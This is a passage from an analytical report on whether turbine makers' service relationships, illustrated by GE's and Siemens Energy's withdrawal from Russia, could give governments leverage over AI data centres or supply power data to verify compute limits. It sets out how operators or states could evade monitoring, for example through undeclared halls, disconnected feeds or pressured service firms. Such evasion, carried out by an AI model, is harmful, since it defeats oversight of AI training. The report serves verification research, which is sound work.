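Siemens Energy (2023) dates its suspension of new business in Russia to the start of the war. Siemens had already run into trouble with its Russian turbine business in 2017, when turbines it had sold for another region ended up in Crimea. Siemens AG, a separate company that was Siemens Energy's largest shareholder, announced in May 2022 that it would wind down its own industrial business in Russia. Siemens (2022) said sanctions were particularly affecting its rail service and maintenance.

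Siemens Energy took a few months longer. According to Interfax's *Siemens Energy starts restructuring business in Russia*, the company told investors in its results for the spring quarter of 2022 that EU sanctions had begun to affect its Russian business significantly after 10 July and had made further work there unviable. By mid-October it had sold its 65% stake in Siemens Gas Turbine Technologies, a joint venture with the Russian manufacturer Power Machines, and a transformer factory in Voronezh. Hart Energy identifies the buyer as Inter RAO, a state-controlled Russian power company. Siemens Energy estimated the cost of closing its Russian activities at about €200 million, in a year when its revenue was €29 billion.

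The joint venture survived under a new name, Modern Gas Turbine Technologies (STGT, from its Russian initials), and probably kept many of its staff and some of its old records. Operators of Siemens turbines could therefore keep dealing with it, but they could no longer count on help from Germany.

### The American ban and GE's halt

GE also suspended its Russian operations in March 2022, but kept supporting existing power customers for another 15 months. It stopped after a new order from OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions. OFAC's *Determination Pursuant to Section 1(a)(ii) of Executive Order 14071* (2023) prohibits American people and companies, wherever they are, from supplying architecture or engineering services to anyone in Russia. It also prohibits anyone from supplying such services from the United States. OFAC signed the order on 19 May 2023, and it took effect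 on 18 June.

The order has two exclusions. American companies may still serve a Russian entity that an American owns or controls, and they may help wind down or sell an entity in Russia that no Russian owns or controls. Neither exclusion would help an ordinary Russian power plant. Unipro, for example, runs five Russian plants but belongs mostly to Germany's Uniper, so the exclusion for American owners doesn't apply to it.

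The order doesn't mention turbines. Its exact reach depends on OFAC's separately published definitions of the two services, as the law firm Thompson Hine notes. But diagnosing a fault or directing an overhaul is engineering in any ordinary sense. In June 2023, however, neither the United States nor the EU had directly sanctioned turbine components, according to TASS's *General Electric discontinues servicing equipment in Russia effective June 19*.

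GE stopped servicing turbines in Russia on Monday, 19 June 2023. Interfax's *GE stops servicing gas turbines in Russia* (2023) puts the capacity of GE's turbines in the Russian power system at about 5 GW. That was about 2% of the country's generating capacity. The plants that used them had a total capacity of about 8 GW. The halt also covered turbines made by Alstom, whose power business GE had bought in 2015.

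The most exposed turbines were the largest and newest. RBC Ukraine's *General Electric stops servicing gas turbines in Russia* points to a turbine at a plant in Kazan, the only one in Russia from GE's most advanced class, the H class. The independent analyst Yuri Melnikov thought Russian manufacturers could not match it and had no plans to try. He also thought neighbouring regions could supply Kazan if the turbine stopped.

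Russian Gas Turbines (RGT) was a joint venture owned 51% by Inter RAO and 49% by GE. Inter RAO said that RGT continued to service turbines under its existing agreements. As a Russian company, RGT could do so without breaking the American ban, although GE's engineers could probably no longer advise it.

The same ban applied to Solar Turbines, another American maker in the Energy Ministry's 2015 count of turbines monitored from abroad. The ban did not directly bind Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which is Japanese. No public account of Mitsubishi's turbine service in Russia after 2022 seems detailed enough to compare with the other two.

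### Pressure by a government, compliance by a company

The record only partly supports describing this as Western governments cutting off Russia's turbine service to force a change of policy. Siemens Energy stopped new business by its own decision, then left when sanctions made the rest unworkable. GE chose to keep serving its power customers and stopped the day after the law required it. *GE stops servicing gas power turbines in Russia* (Flin, 2023) quotes a GE spokesperson who spoke only of evaluating the sanctions and ensuring compliance.

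The American government meant its sanctions to put pressure on Russia. But the ban on engineering services covered bridges and factories as well as turbines, and OFAC set no condition that a power plant could meet to get its service back. Unipro lost GE's service because the company was in Russia, regardless of how it used its turbines.

Withdrawing turbine service to put pressure on an AI site would need a narrower design. A government would have to tell the operator what to change, show that the turbine maker would stop servicing the site if the operator refused, and be able to restore service afterwards. Restoring service in Russia was already difficult by the end of 2022 because Siemens Energy had sold its business there.

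Governments can also exempt a machine they want to keep running. Leave Russia, a database of company exits, records that servicing of the Nord Stream 1 equipment could continue while Siemens Energy's other work in Russia ended. Gas stopped flowing at Portovaya despite the exemption.

### Did GE still receive data?

The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that GE had closed access to its turbine monitoring system when it stopped service. This is the most important detail of the withdrawal for an authority interested in verification, but it is ambiguous. According to the wording quoted in Interfax's *Unipro sees General Electric refuse to service CCGT power units in 2023*, GE closed access "from the Russian Federation". This most naturally means that staff at Russian plants could no longer log in to see GE's analysis of their turbines, but the collection computers at those plants could have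 kept sending readings to GE.

OFAC's order doesn't clearly rule out continued monitoring. It prohibits supplying engineering services to people in Russia, and a company that only receives readings isn't obviously supplying anything. OFAC can also license otherwise prohibited activities, so the US government could have allowed GE to keep monitoring if it had wanted the information.

The data probably stopped. GE may have blocked all traffic to and from Russia. A plant that had lost its service would have had no reason to keep sending readings to an American company, and Russia's rules on monitoring data had already made officials wary of foreign servers. If some readings still arrived, GE would have had less and less information to check them against, because its engineers no longer visited the plants and worn parts no longer came back to its workshops.

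This evidence does not settle whether GE still received data from the turbines. Kommersant's sources were at Russian power companies, so they would have known what their own screens showed but perhaps not what reached GE. GE gave the newspaper no comment. Other outlets relied on the same story, including RFE/RL's *General Electric Stops Servicing Gas Turbines At Russian Thermal Power Plants*, so they do not independently confirm it. Unipro's report that its own specialists assessed its turbines at the end of 2023 shows that it had to manage without GE's advice, which is compatible with either possibility. GE's server records or a plant's firewall logs would settle the question, but neither seems to be public.

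### Unipro learns to inspect its own turbines

Unipro gives the most detailed account of how an operator responded to losing service. GE refused to carry out its obligations at two of the company's plants, Surgutskaya GRES-2 in western Siberia and Shaturskaya GRES near Moscow, so Unipro set up its own repair centre. At the end of 2023, the centre's specialists assessed the condition of the Surgut turbines for the first time and cleared them to run until their next major inspections. Meanwhile, Unipro looked for contractors to recondition the parts in its warehouse and had Russian factories copy parts it used to import.

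Unipro's annual report for 2025, *Годовой отчет ПАО «ЮНИПРО» за 2025 г* (2026), describes three major inspections and claims that Unipro was the first Russian company to carry out planned inspections of this kind without the maker. Unipro finished the first at Shatura in January 2025 and the others at Surgut in May and December, about 19, 23 and 30 months after GE's halt. It therefore had well over a year to prepare for the first.

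Unipro used its own staff and specialists from contractors in what it calls friendly states. It doesn't name the contractors or the countries. Unipro had therefore replaced one foreign supplier partly with others, and was not fully self-sufficient.

The annual report also announces the company's highest output in a decade, 58.5 million MWh. This is weak evidence about the GE turbines. The three units that Unipro inspected have a combined capacity of about 1,200 MW, roughly a tenth of the company's total. Even at full output all year, they would have produced:

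1,200 MW × 8,760 hours ≈ 10.5 million MWh

Most of the other 48 million MWh came from steam units that don't depend on GE's gas turbines. Unipro also brought a modernised 830 MW steam unit into service in March 2025. The inspections are better evidence, although Unipro is the only source for their success and the Russian state has managed Uniper's shares in the company since April 2023.

### The reserve scheme that few owners wanted to extend

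In 2022, the Russian government allowed owners who had trouble getting foreign turbines serviced to ask to keep them in reserve, so that the turbines would last longer. The System Operator, which balances supply and demand on the Russian grid, would then call on these turbines last, and only if the district was short of power. In return, owners gave up as much as 10% of their capacity payment, the money a plant earns for being available.

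The scheme expired on 1 January 2025. According to Interfax's *Mechanism to preserve resources of foreign power turbines not extended* (2025), Fyodor Opadchy, head of the System Operator, said generating companies had shown no great demand to extend it. He concluded that the situation did not look critical or worsening.

As an official, Opadchy had a reason to sound calm, but he was also in a good position to know, because owners had to tell the System Operator every month whether they needed the protection. The protection was fairly cheap to use. An owner would have lost income from selling electricity but kept at least 90% of its capacity payment, so one that expected its turbine to fail would probably have wanted the scheme to continue. The low demand is therefore decent evidence that most owners thought they could keep their turbines running, at least in early 2025.

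The Energy Ministry's figures are only partly reassuring. It counted 22 GW of gas turbine units, about 8% of the power system, and said that 13 GW of this had used less than half of its design life, leaving 9 GW that had used half or more. Design life is also a poor guide to the state of the blades, which wear out much sooner. Even a turbine with most of its design life left may need expensive parts within a year.

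### STGT and the repair shops

The Siemens turbines seem to have fared well. www1.ru's *Russia has mastered its F-class turbine blades* reports that STGT was servicing 34 large turbines in Russia and Belarus, compared with 31 in 2021. The website mostly passes on good news from Russian industry, and its source here is STGT itself. Still, the other figures it gives are plausible. STGT carried out nine major gas turbine inspections in 2025. At that rate it would inspect the whole fleet about every 3.8 years:

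34 turbines / 9 inspections per year ≈ 3.8 years

A turbine with a 24,000-hour inspection interval would reach its inspection in 3.8 years if it ran about 6,300 hours a year, which is normal for a power plant. If STGT had been unable to do the work, or if operators had been running turbines far past their limits, there would probably have been fewer inspections. However, a single year could be unusual, and the number of inspections doesn't show how good they were.

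STGT also installed its own blades in large turbines at two power plants, where intermediate inspections found them reliable. In 2025 it restored about 4,500 hot parts. Operators have signed long contracts with the company. At the Nyagan power plant, for example, it agreed to service three Siemens turbines for six more years, with three major and 14 minor inspections and three new sets of blades, according to www1.ru.

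Other repair firms make larger claims on less evidence. *General Electric and Siemens gas turbine repair mastered at Rosatom* (www1.ru, 2026) says that RIR Energo, part of the Russian nuclear company Rosatom, has completely replaced GE's and Siemens's maintenance and did almost 100 jobs in 2025. That total includes both major repairs and borescope inspections, which are much smaller jobs. RIR Energo has also issued a tender worth nearly 6 billion roubles to replace GE turbines at a plant in Belgorod. The tender doesn't fit easily with a claim of complete success, though the turbines' age could explain it, as could war damage, since Belgorod is close to the Ukrainian border.

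Turboservice, an independent repairer, had fully mastered nine types of turbine and was adding three more, according to www1.ru (2026). Its workshops had no spare capacity, which may mean that operators were waiting for repairs.

RGT opened a workshop in Kaluga that can repair up to 12 turbine sets a year, www1.ru (2026) reports. GE's *Helping maintain high-quality service* describes how GE reconditioned parts for another maker's turbine at a repair centre it had in the same city before the war. It isn't clear whether RGT took over GE's building or staff.

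### Slower progress on replacements

Russia has found it harder to replace foreign turbines than to repair them. Its first domestic heavy-duty gas turbine, the GTD-110M, entered service in October 2024 at the Udarnaya plant near the Black Sea, according to Interfax's *Rostec's TPE launches third generating unit at Udarnaya power plant* (2024). In February 2025, Power Machines had a larger model, the GTE-170, ready to ship to a plant outside Moscow, but the new units there were not due to start until 2027, according to www1.ru's *GTE-170 gas turbine ready for shipment to modernize Kashirskaya GRES* (2025).

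Anton Alikhanov, the industry minister, expected Russian factories to make seven gas turbines in 2026, about the same as the year before, and 12 a year by 2029. He acknowledged that four deliveries were already late. This admission, reported in www1.ru's *Replacement of General Electric Turbines in Russia Stalls*, is more persuasive than most of the site's coverage because it goes against the government's interest. Even if all 12 turbines a year were 170 MW models, they would add about 2 GW, so replacing 22 GW would take 11 years, or longer because new power plants also need some of the turbines.

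Imports have also been slow. In 2022, the Iranian company MAPNA agreed to export 40 gas turbines to Russia. According to *Iran delivers high efficiency gas turbines to Russia* (Aris, 2025), it delivered the first MGT-70 turbine only in September 2025.

Andrey Vorobyov, who runs an engineering company in the state group Rostec, told reporters that repair was difficult because customers had too many different models for anyone to make parts in quantity, experimenting without experience was risky, and there was nowhere to test a repaired engine. He put the cost of repairing a 25 MW engine at about 2 billion roubles, according to TASS's *Russia to prioritize plant modernization over repairing foreign gas turbines*. His company sells Russian replacements, so he had a commercial reason to make repair look unattractive. His comments are more relevant to AI sites than most of the Russian evidence,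 because many of these sites use turbines of about this size.

There is little public evidence of breakdowns, perhaps because there were few or because Russian companies did not disclose them. Operators have probably kept most of the large turbines running, at higher cost and with more risk, while replacements arrive late.

### How much leverage service gives

The case for leverage is that a modern gas turbine needs specialised parts, software and design knowledge that its maker controls. A government with authority over the maker can therefore threaten to stop a turbine in another country without going near it. The operator will eventually have to give way or lose its power supply.

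A turbine in good condition doesn't stop when the service contract ends. It keeps running until something breaks or the operator decides that postponing an overdue inspection any longer is too dangerous.

Suppose all outside service ends at the hypothetical site with ten 30 MW turbines. The turbines are evenly spread through a 24,000-hour inspection cycle, so the most worn has 2,400 hours left, the next 4,800, and so on up to 24,000. The operator's crew can do minor work but not the main inspection, and the operator retires each turbine when that inspection is due.

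Seven turbines can carry the usual 200 MW load at 28.6 MW each. The four least worn have at least 16,800 hours left, so they can run for that long without a break. The other six can share the three remaining places in pairs:

2,400 + 14,400 = 16,800 hours

4,800 + 12,000 = 16,800 hours

7,200 + 9,600 = 16,800 hours

The site could therefore keep running at full load for 16,800 hours, or 23 months. Its reserve would shrink towards the end, and an early breakdown could shorten the period considerably. But 23 months is more than five times the 132 days that 111,000 H100s would need to complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations. A threat to withdraw service would do little to stop a run already under way.

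A stock of spare parts would extend the period. T Plus, a large Russian generating company, told Kommersant that it had expected GE to leave and had enough parts for the time being. Careful operators keep some parts in stock because delivery is slow, and an operator that expects a dispute can order more.

An AI site would find some substitutes easily and others not at all. A site with small turbines could rent a few more from a leasing company, whereas a 400 MW unit in Siberia can't be replaced with a rental. Independent firms also already service the common models. But if a turbine in Kazan failed, Russia could send power from the next region, while a site without a grid connection can't draw power from elsewhere. Its owner would also lose far more money for each hour without power than an ordinary power company does.

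Withdrawing service would give the most leverage over an operator with new or unusual turbines, no stock of parts, no grid connection and an inspection due soon, and the least over a large company that had anticipated the threat. Governments most want leverage over companies or states that plan to defy them, and those are the most likely to have prepared.

### The comparison with chipmaking tools

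Service might give more leverage over the machines that make chips. The Dutch company ASML builds lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Its immersion machines shine deep ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water to print finer patterns. According to Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), China has about 343 of these machines.

TrendForce explains that lithography tools and related equipment need regular calibration, software updates and replacement of worn components. The research firm expects limits on maintenance to have a more lasting effect than a ban on new sales. It thinks third-party repairers would struggle to replace ASML's precision parts, proprietary software and process settings. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), yields, the share of working chips from each wafer, would decline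 within 12 to 18 months without service.

That is only somewhat shorter than the 19 months between GE's halt and Unipro's first major inspection. The bigger difference is that a turbine usually delivers nearly its full output until it needs an overhaul, whereas a lithography machine that drifts slightly out of alignment can keep running while more and more of its chips come out faulty. Russian operators could also turn to several companies that already repaired turbines. No comparable trade exists for ASML's machines, although one could develop.

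The Dutch and American governments have disagreed about using this dependence. In August 2024, Bloomberg reported that the Netherlands would let some of ASML's licences for maintenance and spare parts in China lapse at the end of the year (cited in van Gerven, 2024, *ASML faces more restrictions in China*). If the licences did lapse, ASML still provided service there in 2025. In April 2026, the Dutch government was still allowing servicing that American rules would forbid (van Gerven, 2026, *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*).

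American lawmakers introduced the MATCH Act that same month to close the gap. The bill would ban exports of all immersion machines to China and restrict servicing of those already there. Its definition of servicing covers on-site repairs, remote diagnosis, software updates, calibration and training. The US government would have 150 days to persuade allies to adopt similar rules, and could then act alone. By August, American officials were preparing to press the Netherlands for a near-total ban on sales, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026).

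According to Stanciuc (2026), *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML's business in China unacceptable between partners. In late November 2026, Congress was considering attaching the bill to the annual defence act, with a vote expected in mid-December. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said the United States was not ASML's boss. His government also complained that the United States wanted to restrict an ally's sales while still exporting powerful AI chips to China.

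Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, argued that a cut-off would fail because other technicians could take over the machines, China would build its own maintenance industry, and the West would permanently lose its influence. He has a strong interest in saying so, since Bank of America estimated that a full ban on sales and service could reduce ASML's revenue by 14 to 15%. His claim that others could take over also seems to conflict with the prediction of falling yields within 18 months. Both could be right if production suffered for a few years and then recovered as Chinese engineers learned the work.

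The Russian turbine case supports the second half of his argument more than the first. Operators learned to manage without GE, but their turbines were much simpler machines and they could draw on a long history of independent repair. Chinese chipmakers are stockpiling parts, as T Plus did, which would delay the harm.

A cut-off could also hurt the countries that impose it. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the American think tank CSIS, warns that losing Chinese memory-chip production could raise prices for data-centre operators in the United States, and that China could retaliate with its own export restrictions. A government that withdrew turbine service from a foreign AI site would face a similar but smaller risk, since the other state could order its companies to stop supplying parts or transformers.

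### One relationship, two uses

A government can use a service relationship to monitor a site, but it weakens that ability if it has service withdrawn to punish the operator. When GE stopped work in Russia, it lost its engineers' visits, its inspections and most of its knowledge of which parts had worn out. It may also have lost the sensor readings. Employees of Unipro, Inter RAO and contractors in countries friendly to Russia now have this information, and few of them would answer a Western government's questions.

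Siemens Energy's exit had a similar result by different means. By selling its share of the venture, it transferred a working service business to a Russian state-controlled company. Outsiders would now have to ask STGT how hard 34 large turbines in Russia and Belarus had been running.

The threat alone can have much of this effect, because an operator doesn't have to wait for the cut-off. It will pay to become independent of the maker if:

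probability of a cut-off × loss from a cut-off > cost of independence

At 200 MW, the ten-turbine site can run about 153,000 H100s. At $2.40 per chip per hour, three months without power would cost its owner about $800 million. Suppose a repair crew and a full stock of parts cost $50 million (an invented figure). Paying for them would make sense if the owner saw at least a 6% chance of such a loss. Most owners in a country on bad terms with the maker's government would put the chance higher.

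An operator with its own crew and parts no longer needs to send readings abroad. It may keep the monitoring for convenience, but it can end it in a dispute without losing much. Russia's Energy Ministry wanted turbine data kept in Russia years before any maker withdrew, and the events of 2022 and 2023 will have persuaded other governments that its concern was reasonable. A maker that can credibly promise to keep servicing a site through a political dispute is more likely to keep receiving the site's data, but a government that makes such a promise possible gives up the threat of withdrawing service.

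## What supplier data could add to the verification of AI sites

If a turbine maker had a legal duty to report on AI sites and could keep servicing them through a political dispute, an authority could use the maker's data to check that a declared site operates as its owner says, or to look for undeclared sites. The data are much better suited to checking declared sites.

### Declared and undeclared sites

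Baker and colleagues distinguish between accounting for the use of known data centres and ruling out hidden ones. At a declared site, the authority knows the address and the owner, and it has a claim to test. If the owner of the hypothetical ten-turbine site reports a load of 80 MW but the service company's data show 200 MW, the authority can question the owner and send an inspector.

An authority can't request load data for a site it doesn't know about, so it would do better to start with the service companies' customer lists. It could ask for every customer that generates more than 10 MW around the clock without a grid connection, then cross off the registered AI sites and any mines, factories and gas-processing plants it recognises. GE Vernova's monitoring centre covers about 1,000 power plants, so a small team could check one maker's list by hand. Satellite images or site visits might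 show what the remaining customers are powering.

American financial institutions file suspicious activity reports on their customers with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime office, as Wasil and colleagues describe. In the early 2010s, one bank's report helped uncover an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. A legislature could similarly require turbine service companies to report any customer whose large, steady load they can't explain. But these companies have little experience judging what their customers do, and an operator could explain the load by calling its building a cryptocurrency mine.

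Governments could also check where turbines go after a sale. Wasil and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI hardware, modelled on the US State Department's Blue Lantern programme. Blue Lantern checks exported military goods before a licence is granted and again after shipment. For turbines, the check after delivery would matter most, because a delivery address can be misleading, as it was for the Siemens turbines that ended up in Crimea.

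None of these methods could prove that there are no hidden sites. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that proving something isn't happening often takes an exhaustive search of the ways it could happen. They expect that methods that don't need a state's cooperation would show only the broad shape of its activities, such as its investments in power infrastructure. A foreign maker's customer list would be evidence of this kind.

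### How small a site supplier data could reveal

Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use can reveal small sites. They estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. A state could divide a training run that needs 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of that size, and they think it would accept a 30% increase in cost to do so. This is one reason they would rather track chips from the factory than search for data centres.

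Small AI sites would also be hard to identify from supplier data. A 6 MW site needs only three 2 MW gas engines and perhaps a spare. Hospitals and factories use engines of this size too, and the company that maintains them may be a local dealer with no reason to find the order unusual.

Some proposals would require an authority to find far smaller sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. At 1.3 kW each, 16 H100s draw about 21 kW, which is less than a thousandth of one 30 MW turbine's output and too small to show up in any turbine record.

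Satellites can often find larger sites without supplier data. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection becomes much harder below about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, where data centres don't need the large cooling equipment that makes bigger ones stand out. Their main evidence is a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. With so few small sites, the exact threshold is uncertain. If they are roughly right, supplier data would add little to the search for ordinary large sites. It would be more useful for showing whether a site already found by satellite was running.

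Supplier data could add more if the operator had hidden the building. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. With H100s, a site at the top of that range would need about 130 MW, or five 30 MW turbines and at least one spare, and somebody would have to maintain them. Suppose satellites had an 80% chance of finding the site and service records had a 30% chance (both figures are invented). If the two methods were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be:

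1 − (0.2 × 0.7) = 86%

The real gain would probably be smaller, because an operator hiding a building would also try to avoid outside service companies.

### Power that no utility measures

The strongest case for supplier data is that other kinds of power monitoring can miss on-site generation. Koopmanschap and Barten note that power monitoring depends on the cooperation of utilities, and that an operator of any size can evade it by generating its own power. They add that policies encouraging data centres to bring their own generation may make on-site generation normal. An authority would then find it harder to treat a missing utility account as suspicious.

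Wasil and colleagues suggest that an authority could obtain grid data through espionage or install devices that measure grid activity. Neither method would detect the ten-turbine site, because it has no grid connection, but its service company would still bill for about 70,000 turbine-hours a year. Service companies are therefore an obvious source of readings for the off-grid surveillance that Scher and Thiergart suggest.

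Supplier data could also help detect an evasion method that Wasil and colleagues list, putting the data centre inside a power plant. The turbines would look normal to their maker, and the grid operator would see a plant delivering electricity as usual. But if the maker recorded an output of 500 MW and the grid operator received only 320 MW, the plant would be using 180 MW itself. A gas plant's own pumps and fans need only a small fraction of that, so an inspector would have good reason to visit.

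A state has other ways to generate power covertly. Scher and Thiergart note that naval reactors produce from tens to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, and they think a government could secretly supply hundreds of megawatts to a training run, though not easily. A commercial turbine maker would have no record of a reactor, and the reactor's maintenance companies work for the same government that would be hiding the run.

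### The consent dilemma

The main objection to using supplier data is that it seems to add nothing, whether or not the operator agrees to monitoring. If the operator agrees, inspectors can install a sealed power meter, which gives better evidence than a feed designed for maintenance. If it doesn't agree, it can refuse the feed.

Inspectors could choose where to place a sealed meter and calibrate it, and the seal would show whether anyone had opened it. A meter on the cables into the data hall would measure the electricity the hall used, whether that came from turbines, solar panels or the grid. Baker and colleagues propose putting sensors such as power meters much closer to the chips, with one for every chip or, if the authority can accept larger errors, one for every server rack. A single meter for the hall would be less precise but far easier to install.

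Operators may also refuse to cooperate, which is a serious problem. An operator can disconnect its turbines from remote monitoring, train its own repair crew or hire a firm that doesn't report. Baker and colleagues consider their supplementary measures, including supplier information, either very limited in scope or clearly possible to evade.

An agreement could discourage refusal. Baker and colleagues suggest that an authority could presume that a party that refuses to cooperate is breaking the rules, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or that the agreement could make refusal itself a violation. But either rule could also apply to an operator that refused a sealed meter, so neither gives an authority a reason to prefer the supplier's feed.

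### What supplier data have in their favour

Supplier data already exist, whereas an authority would have to develop, test and install its own equipment. Harack and colleagues note that work on verification equipment for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles began years before the signing. A power meter is simpler than that equipment, but Scher and Thiergart allow one to three years for sensors that measure chips' activity, including power draw. In the meantime, a willing operator could have its turbine maker send the authority the data it already collects.

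This advantage is limited because most AI sites still use grid power. Nobody has published the share of on-site generators that report to a service company. If the operator doesn't consent, the authority may also need a new law before the maker can share data, and passing it could take as long as installing a meter.

Low cost is a weaker argument for supplier data. A service company's software could easily produce a monthly total, but a meter is also cheap compared with the computers. At $2.40 per chip per hour, 111,000 H100s earn about $266,000 an hour. Even if a meter and its installation cost $1 million (an invented figure), the site would earn that in under four hours. The more important advantage may be political, because the service company's crews, unlike foreign inspectors, already visit the site.

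Supplier data can sometimes show what happened at a site before a sealed meter was installed. This is the best reply to the dilemma, especially when an agreement first takes effect. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to enter monitoring through owners' declarations at that point. Suppose an owner declares enough H100s to draw 100 MW, and a new meter confirms that load. If the turbine maker's archive shows that the site drew 200 MW six months earlier, the owner may have moved about 77,000 H100s elsewhere before the inspectors arrived. There might be an innocent explanation, such as a sale, but the authority would know to ask for one.

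Old readings also come from a time when the operator had less reason to falsify them. Turbine makers seem to keep such data for a long time. GE has described an archive of more than 220 million operating hours, which would take 12 years to collect at 50,000 hours a day. But an owner that expected an agreement could ask the turbine maker to delete the site's history, so a government would need to order makers to preserve it before negotiations became public. The archive would also become less useful each year as the sealed meter built up its own record.

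AI companies have good reason to accept ordinary maintenance, since they want their turbines to work and their lenders may insist on a service agreement. It is less clear that they would accept it if the turbine maker had to report how much power they were drawing. Companies with nothing to hide might not mind, but those planning a violation would be among the first to switch to their own crews, leaving the authority with good data mainly about the sites it was least worried about.

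The reply is more convincing for domestic regulation. Scher and Thiergart mostly consider states that would spend billions of dollars to avoid detection, but they think monitoring data centres may be enough against less determined opponents. A company that wants to slightly exceed a limit may not think it worth building a turbine repair business.

Service crews could also provide evidence, even without a data feed. Baker and colleagues mention suppliers' staff among the people who could report a violation, and suggest letting employees confidentially see some of their employer's claims to inspectors. If the authority also showed turbine technicians some of the site's claims, a technician who knew that the site had declared itself idle would realise that a hot turbine was worth reporting. An operator could avoid this by having only its own staff service the turbines, but then more of its employees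 would know about the violation.

### Using supplier data to check a meter

Supplier data can help even after inspectors have installed a sealed meter, because the meter measures only the electricity that passes through it. Suppose the meter on the ten-turbine site's declared data hall shows 80 MW while the turbine maker's data show 200 MW. Cooling equipment on a separate cable and electrical losses might account for 20 or 30 MW. The remaining 90 to 100 MW could be going to a second hall that the owner hasn't declared. In that case, an authority that relied only on the meter would miss about half of the site's electricity use, even though the meter was accurate.

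Inspectors could catch this themselves by metering every generator, but they would have to know about all of them. The turbine maker might know that the operator had added two more.

| | Supplier records | Supplier telemetry | Dedicated sealed meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | About a month for hour counts, a year or more for major inspections | Seconds or minutes to the monitoring centre, longer to the authority | Seconds with a live link, otherwise until the next visit |
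| Resolution | Hours and starts for each machine, usually without load | Load of each monitored machine, if the feed includes output | Load of everything the meter supplies, as often as the agreement allows |
| Independence | Partial: the operator often reports the hours, but crews see the machines | Weak: the operator controls the sensors and the link | Strong: inspectors choose, calibrate and seal the meter |
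| Intrusiveness | Low, because the crews already visit | Little physical intrusion, but a full load history is commercially sensitive | Inspectors have to enter the site to install and check it |
| Survival in a dispute | Old records survive, but new ones stop when service ends | Stops when either company disconnects | Stops if the host state expels the inspectors or the operator disables the meter |

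A sealed meter is therefore also vulnerable in a dispute, but a broken seal or an expelled inspector is much harder to explain away than a maintenance feed that has stopped.

### A monthly statement

In the least demanding design that seems workable, the service company would report each month whether each registered site ran above or below an agreed load. It would send a separate notice if its monitoring ended.

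A register of data centres could start with those above 10 MW, which would keep it manageable. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centres drawing more than 1 MW might have to register, but Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, which rest on a 2023 estimate, imply that between 1,325 and 30,000 worldwide could have that much capacity. Their count above 10 MW is 335 to 1,325, though this is probably too low. Only registered sites with on-site generation would need a statement from a turbine or engine company.

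Each statement could contain:

- the site's registration number and the month
- the number of generators the company monitors, and the number it believes are on the site
- whether the highest daily average load was above or below the agreed figure
- the number of hours for which data are missing
- any generator that someone has added, removed or disconnected from monitoring.

The statement should use the highest daily average because a monthly average could hide a short run. A site that ran at 240 MW for ten days and then shut down for twenty would average only 80 MW over the month.

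The owner's declaration would determine the agreed load. If the owner of the ten-turbine site declares a maximum of 180 MW and output readings could be 3% too high, the site might appear to draw about 185 MW even when it is within the declared maximum, so 190 MW would be a sensible limit. A site that is supposed to be off might have a limit of 2 MW, for lighting and security. Testing one turbine for two hours at 25 MW would add 2.1 MW to the daily average and exceed that limit, so the operator would have to announce tests in advance.

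This works best when one company monitors every generator. If two companies each monitor half of the turbines and both report a load below 100 MW, the total could be anything up to 200 MW. At a site with mixed equipment, such as Abilene, the companies would have to report actual megawatts for the same days, or the authority would have to appoint one of them to combine the readings.

The service company could keep the detailed readings private and still make them hard to alter later without detection. Harack and colleagues describe a method called a cryptographic commitment, in which a computer converts a set of data into a short string of characters. Changing the data would produce a different string. The company would send the string with its statement and keep the hourly readings. In a dispute, it could release the readings, and the authority could check that they produced the same string.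 A match would show that nobody had changed the readings since the statement, but not that the sensors had been accurate.

### Who would receive it

The regulator in the site's own country is the most practical recipient because it has the simplest legal route to the data. Under an international agreement, the regulator could forward the statements to a treaty body. Baker and colleagues think a third party may be easier to trust than a rival government, but it would take longer to set up and would not have a major state's intelligence services.

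In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a technical body would pass everything it received to both the United States and China. This is a good reason to keep the statement simple. An American AI company might accept Chinese officials learning that its site had stayed below 190 MW, but would probably object to their seeing its hourly load.

The draft also sets deadlines that suggest how quickly an authority could follow up. A government that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the explanation isn't satisfactory, the agreement's executive council can call for an inspection, and the host country has to grant access within 24 hours. If the service company had three days to report that its monitoring had ended, and the council decided at once, inspectors could arrive about nine days after the monitoring ended. But the council decides by consensus,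 which would presumably let the United States or China block an inspection on its own territory.

The draft allows at most 20 of these inspections a year in each country. In the earlier example with 1,000 sites and invented failure rates, about 13 sites still had no feed a week after the authority asked their operators to restore it. If that happened every month, a country with 1,000 reporting sites would have 156 unexplained feed losses a year, and a country with 50 would have about eight. The limit would therefore be enough for a small group of sites with on-site generation, but not for a whole national industry.

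### What the statement would miss

The monthly statement would miss most AI sites, because they use grid power and their utilities hold the load data. It would also miss undeclared sites, since the service company would report only on registered ones. Finding undeclared sites would require the customer lists or a duty to report suspicious customers, and both are more demanding than a monthly statement.

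A monthly report is also slow. If the company sends it ten days after the month ends, a run that began on the first of the month could be about 41 days old when the report arrives. With 111,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁷ operations would be less than a third complete by then, but a run of 10²⁶ would have finished after about 13 days. If the site was already drawing 180 MW to answer users' questions, the owner could switch the same computers to a prohibited training run, and every statement would still show a load below 190 MW.

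The design also assumes that the service company is honest. Baker and colleagues consider cases in which a government coordinates chip designers, manufacturers and cloud companies to deceive foreign inspectors. Such a government could also pressure a turbine service company within its borders, and the company would only have to write "below" once a month to take part in the deception.
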